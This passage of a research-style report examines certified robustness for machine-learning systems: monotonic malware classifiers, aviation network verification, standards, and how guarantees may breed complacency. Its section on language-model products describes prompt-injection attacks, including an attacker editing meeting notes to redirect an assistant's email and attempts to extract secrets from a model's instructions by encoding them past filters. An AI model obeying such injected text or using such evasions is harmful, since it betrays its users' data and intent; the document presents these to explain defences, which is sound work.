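| Original | Yes | Yes | No | 5 (blocked) | 5 (blocked) |
| With a signature added | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 (allowed) | 5 (blocked) |
| Rewritten to leave backups alone | Yes | No | No | 3 (allowed) | 3 (allowed) |

The third version evades both models because the attacker has removed a malicious feature. Disguising the code so that the software can't detect what it does would have the same effect. The guarantee also depends on how engineers define the features. If one feature were the proportion of a file that is encrypted, an attacker could lower it by padding the file with ordinary text.

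Under the monotonic guarantee, an attacker cannot escape detection by adding harmless material, however much they add, but the guarantee does not cover removals. An ℓp certificate covers changes in every direction, but only within a small radius.

Because the monotonic model ignores harmless features, it can block legitimate programs. A backup program might encrypt files, delete old backups and carry a trusted signature, which gives it the same features as the signed ransomware, so the model would block both. Raising the threshold to allow such programs would let more malware through, which may be why Microsoft's monotonic models detected less malware overall than its ordinary ones.

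Microsoft therefore ran monotonic classifiers beside its ordinary models, adding the guarantee to its existing protection, and used another model to combine the results. By the time of the post it had three monotonic classifiers. Each month, one of them blocked malware on an average of 200,000 devices that the others had missed. The cloud service also gave some protection, since attackers couldn't test their malware against the models without letting Microsoft observe them.

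Combining monotonic models with ordinary ones may weaken the guarantee. If an alarm from a monotonic model is enough to block a file, the guarantee covers the whole product. If the combining model weighs that alarm against scores from ordinary models, an attacker could still get a malicious file through by adding harmless features that lower those scores. Microsoft did not explain which design it uses. It called monotonic models a standard component of the product, but that description is about seven years old and is weak evidence of what the software contains in 2026.

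Randomized smoothing for security software is still at the research stage. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) applies it to language models used to detect attacks in network traffic. The method adds noise only to the features that a remote attacker can set directly, such as port numbers and packet sizes. Each dataset has 14 to 27 of these, so converting an ℓ2 guarantee into a bound on the change to each feature loses much less than it does with images. For 14 features, an ℓ2 radius of 0.19 covers every change of up to 0.05 to each feature, because 0.05 × √14 ≈ 0.19. For a photograph with 150,528 values, the required radius would be 19.4.

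On two of three benchmark datasets, the models correctly classified and certified between 55% and 100% of samples at this level. On the third, Li's usual training method failed, and the models needed more noisy training examples to reach useful results. The certificates don't cover features that an attacker can influence only indirectly, such as the average rate of traffic in both directions.

### Neural networks in aircraft

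Aviation has long required evidence before new software is used in flight, and some of its neural networks are small enough to verify. In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, published the results of ForMuLA, a joint project. They applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error would not directly affect an aircraft in flight.

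EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports that formal methods and supporting statistical techniques helped to check the training data and the network's behaviour. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a talk by a Collins researcher, lists stability, robustness and monotonicity among the properties examined. Stability means that small changes to an input don't cause large changes in the output. Robustness, in aviation, refers to behaviour near the edge of the conditions a system is designed for. EASA concluded that the tools needed further development before they could handle larger models.

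In a second project, Cofer and two colleagues used the verifier Marabou to examine a Boeing network that steers an aircraft away from others. They found that when both aircraft fly in the same direction and are less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turns its own aircraft away, as intended. But they also found a case in which the network does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

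Anyone can confirm the failure by running the network on the inputs that cause it. The claim that the network *always* turns away in the first situation depends on Marabou being correct, and Marabou gave a false result on a different type of network in the 2023 verification competition.

Cofer also describes a demonstration on a test aircraft in which a monitor could switch from the network's plan to a backup planner's. The team tried it with a deliberately defective network.

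Regulators have begun with less critical functions. Aviation standards grade software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level D, where its effects would be minor. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) compares the European and American approaches as of about 2025. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) planned to write general guidance first and to initially exclude machine learning from functions at levels A and B. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) preferred to work through individual applications.

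Its first example was a small Collins network that recommends a cruising altitude. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins supplied test results and descriptions of the network, its training data and its operating conditions. The FAA then approved a document setting out how this evidence could satisfy its rules. The approval settled what Collins had to show, but did not put the network into service. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not list a formal proof among the evidence.

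European and American standards bodies have been writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. They scheduled the first edition for mid-2026 and limited it to levels C and D because they had not agreed on A and B.

Formal proofs could still become part of the evidence that aviation regulators accept. EASA wants developers to give measurable bounds on how well a model will handle new inputs, and was exploring formal methods as one acceptable way to meet its objectives. The FAA wants evidence of a model's sensitivity, meaning how much its output changes when its input does, and a Lipschitz bound limits this sensitivity. The FAA was also concerned that the draft standard focused on how developers build a model rather than on the finished model, which a verifier examines.

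Cofer proposes treating simple networks differently from complex ones. A network with a few numerical inputs, each within a known range, could in principle perform even level A functions if formal methods, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing showed that it had no unintended behaviour. For level D functions, he suggests ordinary testing with some added documentation. Networks that interpret camera images, which have the most familiar problems with adversarial examples, could not yet meet the stricter requirements. Proofs would therefore be most useful for small networks that perform critical functions.

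### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Where appropriate, developers must take measures against adversarial examples, poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality. A robustness certificate could serve as evidence only of robustness to adversarial examples. The article doesn't mention formal proofs or set a minimum certified radius. It allows developers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans.

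The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to choose, apply and manage formal methods for proving that a neural network is robust. It does not specify how much robustness a particular product needs.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) names adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the main defences against adversarial examples in the 2025 edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It warns that formal verification scales poorly, takes a lot of computation and supports only some of the operations that networks use. The taxonomy is guidance and does not require anyone to use any of the three defences.

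The European standard EN 304 223 covers AI security more broadly. DSIT says it builds on a British code of practice whose 13 principles run from a system's design to its retirement. Half of the AI security providers in DSIT's 2026 survey referred to these documents when creating or selling their services. A robustness certificate would help with only a small part of what these documents cover.

### Language-model products

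Language models are much too large for exact verifiers, and it is hard to define which small changes to a sentence preserve its meaning. Developers have instead applied formal methods to the software around the model.

Amazon made its Automated Reasoning checks generally available in August 2025, as part of a service for building applications on language models. The customer supplies a document, such as a company's leave policy, and the service turns it into logical rules for the customer to review. When the language model answers a question, the service translates the answer into the same logical form. A solver then checks whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or depends on unstated facts.

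Suppose the policy grants parental leave after one year of employment, and a chatbot tells someone with eight months' service that they qualify. The solver can prove that the answer breaks the rule. But if the translation step reads "eight months" as "eight years", the solver will prove that the answer follows the rule. Although the logic is certain, there can be mistakes in the translation or in the rules themselves. Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy", which is a measured success rate for the whole process, not a proof that every approved answer is right.

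According to Amazon's documentation, the checks don't cover attacks on the model. They examine whatever text they receive, even if an attacker has manipulated it, so Amazon advises customers to add separate filters against prompt injection. The checks also ignore parts of an answer that the rules don't cover, and Amazon recommends another control to keep conversations on permitted topics. The service only reports its findings, so the customer's own software has to handle any blocking or correction.

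CaMeL, a research design published in 2025 by Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, limits what a prompt injection can achieve, since a language model may obey malicious instructions. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads untrusted material such as emails and web pages, but can't use any tools. A separate interpreter runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before every action.

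Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting. The first model writes a program that finds the meeting notes, extracts Bob's address and the document's name, fetches the document and sends it. An attacker who has edited the notes can't add a step that deletes files, because the first model writes the program before the second model reads the notes. The attacker can still replace Bob's address with another. The interpreter records that the address came from the notes, so a suitable policy would stop the email or require the user to confirm it.

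The guarantee holds however persuasive the injected text is, provided that the interpreter works correctly and the policy forbids the harmful action. In the later version of the paper, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks in a standard test with this protection, against 84% for an undefended system. An attacker can still make the second model produce a false summary, which can mislead the user without triggering a forbidden action. Someone also has to write the policies, and users who see too many requests for confirmation may start approving them without reading. CaMeL's designers acknowledge these limits and add that information can leak indirectly, for example through how many times a program performs an action. CaMeL can work alongside defences that make the model itself harder to fool.

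Simpler controls outside the model can also help. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested nine defence configurations against over 20,000 attacks by an automated attacker, which tried to extract secrets hidden in a model's instructions. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a filter in separate software that checked each response against fixed rules before the user saw it, and it let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

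That is a test result, although part of it could be proved. A filter that blocks every response containing an exact password will stop that password whatever the attacker tells the model. It is not guaranteed to stop the password if the model spells it backwards or encodes it, unless the rules cover those forms too. Most of the team work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences. They recommend that only trusted staff use a system for sensitive work until someone has verified its defences.

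## Whether guarantees lead operators to drop other measures

Microsoft ran its malware classifiers with robustness guarantees alongside its existing ones. Cullen and colleagues fear that other operators will instead treat a guarantee as a reason to do without other protection.

### The complacency argument

Cullen and colleagues argue that today's certificates "may provide more security theater than actual security". Security theatre means measures that make people feel safer without doing much to protect them.

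They argue that researchers' terms "certified" and "guaranteed" suggest complete protection to someone who has heard of adversarial examples but knows nothing about norms and radii. A manager who understands the terms that way may neglect other defences, and developers may stop trying to improve the model.

Two further pressures can apply even when everyone understands the proof. In a small organisation, recording certificates may be enough to satisfy an auditor. A company may also advertise a guarantee while saying little about its limits. Cullen and colleagues take this concern from work on differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. More noise gives more privacy but makes the statistics less useful, so a company has a reason to be vague about how much it adds.

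They also answer two objections. The first is that partial protection is still better than none. They agree, but think security theatre is highly likely as long as researchers present certificates as guarantees. The second is that certificates are still research tools for specialists, who ought to know the limits. They reply that people without technical training will also hear about the results, and may overestimate them unless the results come with a clear explanation.

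Researchers who develop certificates had given a similar warning five years earlier. In the social impact statement of their 2020 paper, Mohapatra and colleagues called progress on certification a "double-edged sword". They feared that people who adopted it blindly would gain a false sense of security and put neural networks into self-driving cars and air traffic control too soon. They warned that a robustness guarantee does not mean anyone understands the model or that it is safe to deploy. Yet they also hoped that guarantees would make people feel more secure and lead to wider use of deep learning. The warning and the hope are compatible only if people's confidence matches what the proof covers.

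Both papers make arguments about how people will behave, but neither measured that behaviour. Cullen and colleagues ask for research on how the way certificates are presented affects expectations. They explain that there is little such research because academics rarely get to see how organisations manage security, and findings from one organisation may not apply to another.

### Misreading, spending and checking

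A guarantee could weaken an operator's protection in three ways. Operators might misread it and believe that it covers rotated images or proves that labels are correct. They might understand it but fund it with money from other defences. Or they might keep every defence but apply them less carefully, for example when a reviewer glances at certified inputs and studies only the rest.

Each route needs separate evidence and a separate remedy. A clearer description would help someone who has misread the guarantee, but would do little for a reviewer whose attention drifts after weeks without an attack. Moving money away from other measures can be the right decision if the guarantee covers enough attacks.

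Suppose a system has a filter that stops 60% of all attacks, and the operator adds a certified model that stops every attack within its certified limit. Assume that 20% of attacks fall within that limit and that the filter works equally well on attacks inside and outside it. Out of 100 attacks, the certified model stops 20 and the filter stops 48 of the other 80, so 32 succeed.

| Protection | Attacks that succeed |
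|---|---|
| Filter alone | 40% |
| Filter and certified model | 32% |
| Certified model alone | 80% |

Adding the certified model prevents 8 breaches per 100 attacks, but removing the filter afterwards causes 48 more. If more than one in six operators who adopted a certified model then dropped the filter, certified models would increase the average number of breaches.

Neglecting the filter can have the same effect more slowly. If nobody updates it and the share of attacks it stops falls from 60% to 50%, then 40 of the 80 attacks outside the limit succeed, and the overall attack success rate returns to the original 40%. In general, if the filter initially stops a share f of attacks and the certificate covers a share c, the operator ends up worse off than before once the filter's rate falls below (f − c)/(1 − c).

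That threshold drops to zero when c equals f. If the certificate covered 60% of attacks, an operator could remove the filter, still have a breach rate of 40% and save the cost of running it. The damage comes from overestimating c. An operator who believes that the certificate covers 90% of attacks, when it covers 20%, will expect a breach rate of 10% without the filter and get 80%.

The 20% can also change as attackers change their methods. If they all move outside the limit, an operator who relies only on the certified model stops no attacks, while one who kept the filter still stops 60%.

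### Evidence that people misread guarantees

No published study appears to have measured what operators or users do after being shown robustness certificates. The closest study is about investment advice. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could invest any part of it through an online bank.

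Three groups had an automated adviser. One of them learned nothing about its quality. Another read that TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, had approved it. The third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that it worked correctly. A fourth group had a human adviser with a professional qualification. Everyone then chose a sum to invest and answered questions about the adviser:

| | No information | TÜV approval | Proof | Human |
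|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Sense of understanding the adviser, from 1 to 5 | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

Only the sense of understanding differed between the three automated advisers by more than chance could easily explain. The results, from groups of about 130 people, make it unlikely that the proof raised trust by more than about 0.1 points.

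The investments are harder to interpret. Tausch and colleagues emphasise the €15,000 gap between the medians, but many people chose round sums such as €50,000 or €80,000, so a few people can move the median a long way. The averages differ by only about €4,300. A rough 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from €3,000 less with the proof to €12,000 more, so the study can't rule out either no effect or a sizeable one.

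Participants' sense of understanding fits the complacency argument better. Those who read about the proof felt they better understood how the adviser worked and what its limits were. Tausch and colleagues count this as a benefit, but they did not test whether the feeling was accurate. The description also included a warning that the proof did not ensure proper standards and processes, which an advertisement might leave out.

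The results apply only loosely to operators, because the participants were lay people with no real money at stake, and they were deciding how far to rely on an adviser, not which defences to keep. Tausch and colleagues plan a follow-up with financial incentives and a fuller explanation of the proof. They also suggest testing professionals, such as people who buy these systems for banks, because professionals may respond differently.

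An earlier experiment, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), similarly found that seals of approval on AI systems generally did not change people's trust, though trust rose among participants who trusted the organisation that issued the seal. Participants wanted formal verification most, even though they understood seals for it least. Other experiments have found that a simple label does raise lay people's trust. None of these studies involved a robustness certificate.

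A clearer case of misreading comes from online shopping. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor of a seal certifying a website's business and security practices. Shoppers who saw it expected better products, although the seal did not cover product quality. An operator who assumes that a prediction certified as stable is also correct would make the same kind of mistake.

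Differential privacy is a closer parallel, because it too offers a mathematical guarantee whose strength depends on a number that few people can interpret. Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, report that people are more willing to share data when the leaks they care about become less likely. But the descriptions in use set people's expectations haphazardly, and can mislead them depending on how the system works. For instance, "protected by differential privacy" can describe a system in which a phone adds noise to data before sending it, or one in which the company collects the exact data and adds noise only to the statistics it publishes. Only the first system hides the exact data from the company's own staff.

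Better understanding does not always make people more cautious. *To share or not to share* (2023) describes a 2017 study of randomized response, a technique that disguises individual answers by sometimes replacing them at random. People who understood how it altered their data were more likely to feel comfortable sharing it, which may be reasonable if the protection is good. The privacy studies therefore show that a formal promise and its wording can affect whether people share data, but none of them looked at whether an organisation dropped another safeguard.

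### Lessons from verified software

Software engineers have used formal proofs for much longer than machine learning researchers have, and independent reviewers have examined some of the results. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three systems that keep data consistent across several computers, all with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, 11 in the code connecting the verified part to the operating system and network, three in specifications and two in verification tools. They found no errors in the verified protocols themselves.

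The same year, Vanhoef and Piessens published KRACK, an attack on the handshake that protects Wi-Fi connections. In this handshake, a device and an access point exchange four messages to agree on an encryption key. An attacker who blocks the last message makes the access point resend the third. A vulnerable device then reinstalls the same key and resets its packet counter. It encrypts new packets with counter values it has already used with that key, which lets the attacker decrypt some of the traffic.

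Other researchers had proved in 2005 that the handshake keeps the key secret. The KRACK attack doesn't contradict their proof, because the attacker never learns the key. The proof did not cover how often a device may install the key. KRACK came twelve years after the proof, but nobody knows whether the proof led people to examine the handshake less carefully.

Newer cases follow the same pattern. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries whose developers use formal verification. Nine were in code that no proof covered, and one of these caused decryption failures in part of the encryption used by the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant and a false proof. A program that exactly matches a faulty specification can still be wrong.

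Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* gives a more favourable account of libcrux and an older library. In the author's decade of experience, bugs repeatedly appeared in unverified parts, such as the code connecting a library to other programs, while large verified components stayed free of them. Kobeissi's four cases conflict with that account, but in both, most of the problems arise outside what was proved. Kobeissi's *Verification Facade* (2026) concerns deliberate cases, in which insecure code passes for verified because the verification covers less than it appears to.

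What these cases show about the limits of proofs applies well to certified models, which also depend on ordinary code, a specification and a verifier, any of which can be wrong. The cases are much weaker evidence that proofs make people complacent. A bug in unverified code shows that the proof had a gap, but it shows complacency only if someone tested or reviewed that code less because the proof existed. Neither Fonseca's team nor Kobeissi checked for this by comparing the verified systems with similar unverified ones.

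### Evidence that people spend less elsewhere

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risks when a safeguard makes people feel protected. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975, when he argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, enough to cancel out the reduction in deaths. Later work has often found a smaller effect or none. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that the laws saved lives, with no significant sign of more dangerous driving.

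Research on risk compensation in computer security is thinner. For *It's All About the Benjamins* (2011), Christin, Egelman and colleagues offered people small payments to download and run an unknown program. Of those who saw the offer, 22% ran the program for one cent and 43% ran it for one dollar. Computers with security software were slightly more likely to have malware. Their owners may have taken more risks because they felt protected, or they may have installed the software because they already had a problem. The researchers did not assign security software at random, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

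Even a firm result about home users would be weak evidence about companies. A driver or a home user can start taking more risks at once without asking anyone. In a company, dropping a filter usually means changing a budget or a design, and other people may have to approve it. Cullen and colleagues note that the widely used security standard ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST's risk management framework both treat the governance of AI systems as continuous work that draws on several kinds of assessment. An operator who follows them would have trouble justifying reliance on one certificate.

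Shifting money is therefore the route with the least evidence, although it does the most damage in the invented example. The surveys of practitioners also provide little evidence about it, because they recorded which protections organisations had but not whether buying one led them to cancel another.

### Evidence that people check less

Psychologists have studied reduced checking in detail, mostly in simulations of flying and industrial control. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked volunteers to steer a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel, and step in when an automatic system monitoring the engine gauges missed a fault. The volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability rose and fell during the session. In a second experiment, volunteers who only had to monitor the gauges caught nearly all of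 the failures.

*To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* summarises later reviews of such findings. Complacency appears most consistently when automation is highly reliable, which is also when organisations most want to use it. It results from how attention, the situation and the machine interact, not just from individual carelessness. As systems become more reliable, people monitor them less actively and may become less able to notice or deal with a failure.

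Certified models partly fit the conditions of these experiments, because a sound certificate is about as constant as a safeguard can be within its limit, and a reviewer with a long queue has other work to do. Suppose a system marks each image as certified or not, and a person checks a sample of both. If reviewers learn that certified images are almost never wrong, they will probably spend less time on them. An attacker who can spoof certificates would then get a wrong answer past the automatic check, and the reviewer would also pay it less attention.

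But many deployed models run without anyone watching each decision, and this kind of complacency can only affect operators who have people checking.

Official approval can also lower vigilance, at least at first. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an online study in which 644 people used an AI tool to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, participants who were told the tool had official approval rated their trust in it at 3.53 and their vigilance at 3.67, compared with 3.19 and 3.87 for the other participants. After they had used it, the approval had no direct effect on either rating, and the tool's reliability mattered most.

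Participants corrected their first impression because they could see how well the tool worked. Operators may not get that chance, because attacks can be rare and successful ones can go unnoticed. A certified system may therefore seem perfect for months whether or not it would withstand a serious attacker. The study also found that when the tool was unreliable, people who knew of the approval followed the tool's correct advice more often, so some of the extra trust was justified.

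Some people are ready to skip checks even without a guarantee. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people briefly tried an AI system that helps researchers review scientific literature, and 22 said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking, though they did not have to act on this. The paper also cites research on interfaces that make people stop and think before they accept an AI's answer. These interfaces reduce over-reliance, but people find them less useful, so a company that wants to keep its reviewers alert may have to accept slower work and some complaints.

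### Reasons to doubt the argument

Certificates can't have caused much complacency so far, because few organisations seem to use them. Cullen and colleagues themselves describe certification research as far from ready for use. They worry about a future in which more operators have certificates, and the lack of harm today is weak evidence of what would happen then.

False confidence also arises without proofs. Some security analysts assumed that popular machine learning libraries were safe, and the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 were supported by test results rather than certificates. An operator who trusts a reported attack success rate near zero may drop a filter just as readily as one who trusts a certificate. A study of certificates should therefore compare them with other defences that look equally strong, because a comparison with no defence would not separate the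 effect of the guarantee from the effect of feeling protected.

Companies that have described systems with formal guarantees have mostly added the guarantee to other protection, as Microsoft did with its malware models and as Amazon advises for its automated reasoning checks. Cryspen, which has a commercial interest in verified software, says manual review and testing are as essential for verified libraries as for unverified ones. These examples are evidence against the idea that a guarantee naturally displaces other measures, but the sample is biased, because a company that had dropped its filters after buying a certified model would have little reason to publish the fact, and a vendor's advice doesn't show what its customers do.

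A proof can even make people more careful, because someone has to write down what it assumes. An ℓ2 certificate specifies a norm and a radius, so a security engineer can see that it does not cover rotations. A claim that a defence "resists known attacks" gives the engineer much less information about its limits. After the KRACK attack on WPA2, researchers could identify exactly what the proof had left out. Stated assumptions help only if people read them, and a product page may not mention them.

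Kobeissi's comparison of two projects suggests that presentation makes a practical difference. Libcrux and the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library had the same types of gap between proof and code, but the projects differed considerably in how they managed those gaps, including how systematically they documented them, whether they reran the proofs automatically as the code changed, and how clearly they stated what the proofs covered. Mohapatra and colleagues also stated the limits of their method in their paper. If clear statements of scope work, the problem that Cullen and colleagues describe comes from how people present certificates and could be fixed without abandoning them. Nobody has yet tested whether such statements change what operators do.

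### A study that could settle the question

An experiment could test all three routes together. It would recruit people who make security decisions about machine learning, including engineers, security staff and the managers who approve their budgets. Everyone would run the same simulated system under the same attacks, and the researchers would assign them at random to one of four groups:

| Group | What participants learn about the model |
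|---|---|
| Ordinary model | It has no special protection |
| Tested model | In tests, it stopped 20% of attacks |
| Certified model | It has a robustness certificate, described as vendors usually would |
| Certified model with scope | The same, plus a list of attacks the certificate does not cover |

The last three groups would have the same model, so any difference in behaviour would come from the description. Comparing the tested and certified descriptions would show whether a guarantee causes more complacency than an ordinary defence, and comparing the two certified descriptions would show whether a plain statement of scope prevents it.

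A short quiz would test whether participants misread the certificate, for example by asking whether it covers a rotated image and whether a certified label can be wrong. Participants would then divide a fixed budget among the filter, monitoring and human review. To encourage careful choices, they would earn more if fewer attacks succeeded. To measure checking, they would review a stream of inputs over several weeks, with long quiet periods and a few attacks outside the certified limit, because short sessions would miss the slow loss of attention that the flight experiments suggest.

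The invented figures from earlier give a rough idea of how many participants an experiment would need. If 10% of the operators with an ordinary model drop the filter anyway, their group's average breach rate is 46%, because those who drop it stop nothing. The certified group does worse than that only if more than about 29% of its members drop the filter. With about 70 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Finding a smaller effect, such as a rise from 10% with the tested model to 18% with the certified one, would take about 300 people in each group. Security professionals are hard to recruit in such numbers, which may be one reason the existing studies relied on lay people.

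A simulation would still leave out the committees, auditors and suppliers that influence real decisions. Researchers could follow organisations that adopt certified models at different times, record each one's other protections before and after adoption, and compare them with similar organisations that have not yet adopted one. They would also need to record why an organisation dropped a protection, since removing a filter that the certificate makes redundant is not complacency. This kind of study would have to wait until enough organisations use certified models.

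## How layers are arranged around a certified model

An operator who keeps other defences alongside a certified model must decide where to put them. A defence in the wrong place can shrink a certificate or make it false, even when every component works as designed.

### One file's path through a malware scanner

Suppose a company scans every email attachment before its staff can open it. The scanner turns each file into a list of numbers, called features, such as the share of the file that is encrypted. A smoothed model then labels the file malicious or harmless and certifies the label against small changes to the features. An attacker sends ransomware disguised as an invoice. Seven layers can stop it or limit the damage, and two of them do their work long before the email arrives:

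| Layer | What it stops | What it costs | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data provenance | Training files from unknown sources | Staff time and fewer training files | A signed list of files and labels |
| Training | Harm from a few poisoned files that got through | Computing and some accuracy | A fixed model with test results |
| Input screening | Known malware and malformed files | Some false alarms | An unpacked file in a standard format |
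| Certified model | Small changes to the features | Thousands of model runs per file | A label with a radius, or an abstention |
| Output check | Labels that conflict with other evidence | Delay | A decision to release, block or hold |
| Limits on actions | Damage by malware that passed every check | Inconvenience for staff | Alerts about forbidden actions |
| Logging and recovery | Lasting damage and repeat attacks | Storage and privacy risks | Restored files and new training examples |

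Checks on the data have to come before training because a certificate takes the finished model as given. If poisoned files have taught the model that one family of ransomware is harmless, the certificate can cover that wrong label. Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data limits this harm. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses the internal details of the voting models to calculate the worst-case damage from wrong training labels. *FullCert* (2024) treats training and prediction as a single function and uses intervals to bound the result when an attacker changes both the training data and the live input. These intervals become looser over the many calculations in training, which makes the approach hard to extend to large models.

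Screening comes before the certified model mainly to save computation. If a list of known files is enough to classify 90,000 of the 100,000 attachments that arrive in a day, a model that needs 2,000 runs per file runs 20 million times instead of 200 million. The screen must also unpack files exactly as employees' computers do, or every later layer may examine a harmless version of a file that is dangerous when someone opens it.

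A screen can also have a guarantee. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes one that rejects inputs when the winning label has only a small lead. If a Lipschitz bound is known, an attack within the size limit can push an input only a certain distance past the boundary between two labels. The wrong label's lead must therefore be small, so the screen catches every successful attack within that limit. Nobody can calculate a useful bound for most pretrained networks, so the method estimates one near each input. The guarantee holds only where the estimate is high enough. Elsewhere, only test results support the method's effectiveness.

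The output check uses evidence the model did not. It might send an unsigned program from a new sender to a sandbox, an isolated computer that runs the file and records what it does, even if the model has certified the file as harmless. Limits on actions work regardless of the label the model gives. Microsoft's antivirus software, for example, can stop unauthorised programs from altering files in chosen folders, even when an attacker has spoofed a certificate. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists similar controls for AI agents, including permissions restricted to what the task needs, human approval, and a way to undo actions.

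### How earlier steps change a certificate

A certificate covers changes to the input the model receives, but an attacker changes the raw file or picture. If a processing step between the raw input and the model can enlarge a change by up to a factor L, the certified radius for the raw input is the model's certified radius divided by L, as *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) proves. If there are several steps, L is the product of their factors.

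Take an image model that certifies a picture at an ℓ2 radius of 1.2. Before the model runs, the system doubles the picture's width and height by copying each pixel into a block of four. Every changed value then appears four times, which doubles the ℓ2 size of the change, since √4 = 2. The system also triples the contrast. Together the two steps multiply the attacker's change by six:

| Stage | Size of the attacker's change | Largest change the certificate covers |
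|---|---|---|
| Raw picture | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| After enlarging | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| After raising the contrast | 1.8 | 1.2 |

An engineer who compared the raw change of 0.3 with the reported radius of 1.2 would wrongly conclude that the certificate covered it.

The malware scanner has the same problem if it rescales its features to have a similar spread. Suppose the encrypted share of a file typically varies by 0.05, and the scanner divides the share by 0.05. This multiplies any change by 20, so a radius of 0.5 at the model covers a change of only 2.5 percentage points in the encrypted share.

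Some cleaning steps have no finite L. If a step turns every value below 0.5 into 0 and every other value into 1, raising a value from 0.499 to 0.501 changes the result by 1, which is 500 times the original change. This factor grows without limit as the two values get closer to 0.5. A radius calculated after such a step therefore gives no radius for the raw input.

The remedy is to certify the preprocessing step and the model together. Resizing is a linear operation, so a verifier can treat it as an extra first layer of the network. *REaaS* (2023) applies the same idea to a cloud service that turns customers' images into features, which each customer classifies with their own small model. The customer calculates a certified radius for the features, and the service converts it into a radius for the raw image. The service tries a radius for the image, bounds how far the features could move,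 and adjusts the radius until it is close to the largest its bounds can guarantee. The customer needs two requests per image, whereas randomized smoothing through the same service would need one for every noisy copy.

With smoothing, the operator can add noise to the raw input before any cleaning. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) puts a denoiser in front of an existing classifier and smooths the two as a single model. The proof then covers the raw image regardless of what the denoiser does, but the denoiser has to run on every noisy copy.

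Even a correct certificate can be easy to misread when a system processes its input in several ways. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, smoothed models that recognise spoken keywords and everyday sounds. On everyday sounds, adding the noise to features extracted from each recording gave a certified accuracy of 68.4%, against 65.5% for adding it to the recording itself. The higher figure covers changes to the features, but an attacker changes the sound, so it isn't evidence of better protection. On keywords, cutting off loud peaks after adding the noise lowered certified accuracy from 92.3% to 80.1%, and that certificate covers the model and the cutting step together. Park and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a radius also state where the noise enters, how the system sets the volume, and what processing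 follows.

### Why certified models cannot simply be chained

A screen that only rejects inputs cannot turn one answer into another. At worst, a small change to an input makes the system reject it instead of answering. Passing the rejected inputs to a second model is riskier.

A cascade runs several certified models in a fixed order and returns the first certified answer. If no model can certify the input, the cascade returns the last model's answer without a certificate. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the cascade's certificates can be false even though each one comes from a sound certifier.

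Suppose a malware scanner reduces each file to one number, and a certificate must cover changes of up to 1 in that number. Model 1 labels files below 5 malicious and all others harmless. Model 2 uses the same rule with a boundary of 8. Both certifiers are exact, so each model certifies every file whose number is more than 1 from that model's boundary.

| File | Model 1 | Model 2 | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
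| 5.5 | Harmless, no certificate | Malicious, certified | Malicious, certified |
| 6.2 | Harmless, certified | Malicious, certified | Harmless, certified |

The cascade certifies the file at 5.5 as malicious. An attacker who moves it by 0.7, well within the certified limit, gets it certified as harmless. Neither model has changed its label or issued a false certificate. The certificate at 5.5 guarantees only that Model 2's label will stay the same, but the cascade uses Model 1 at the file's new position.

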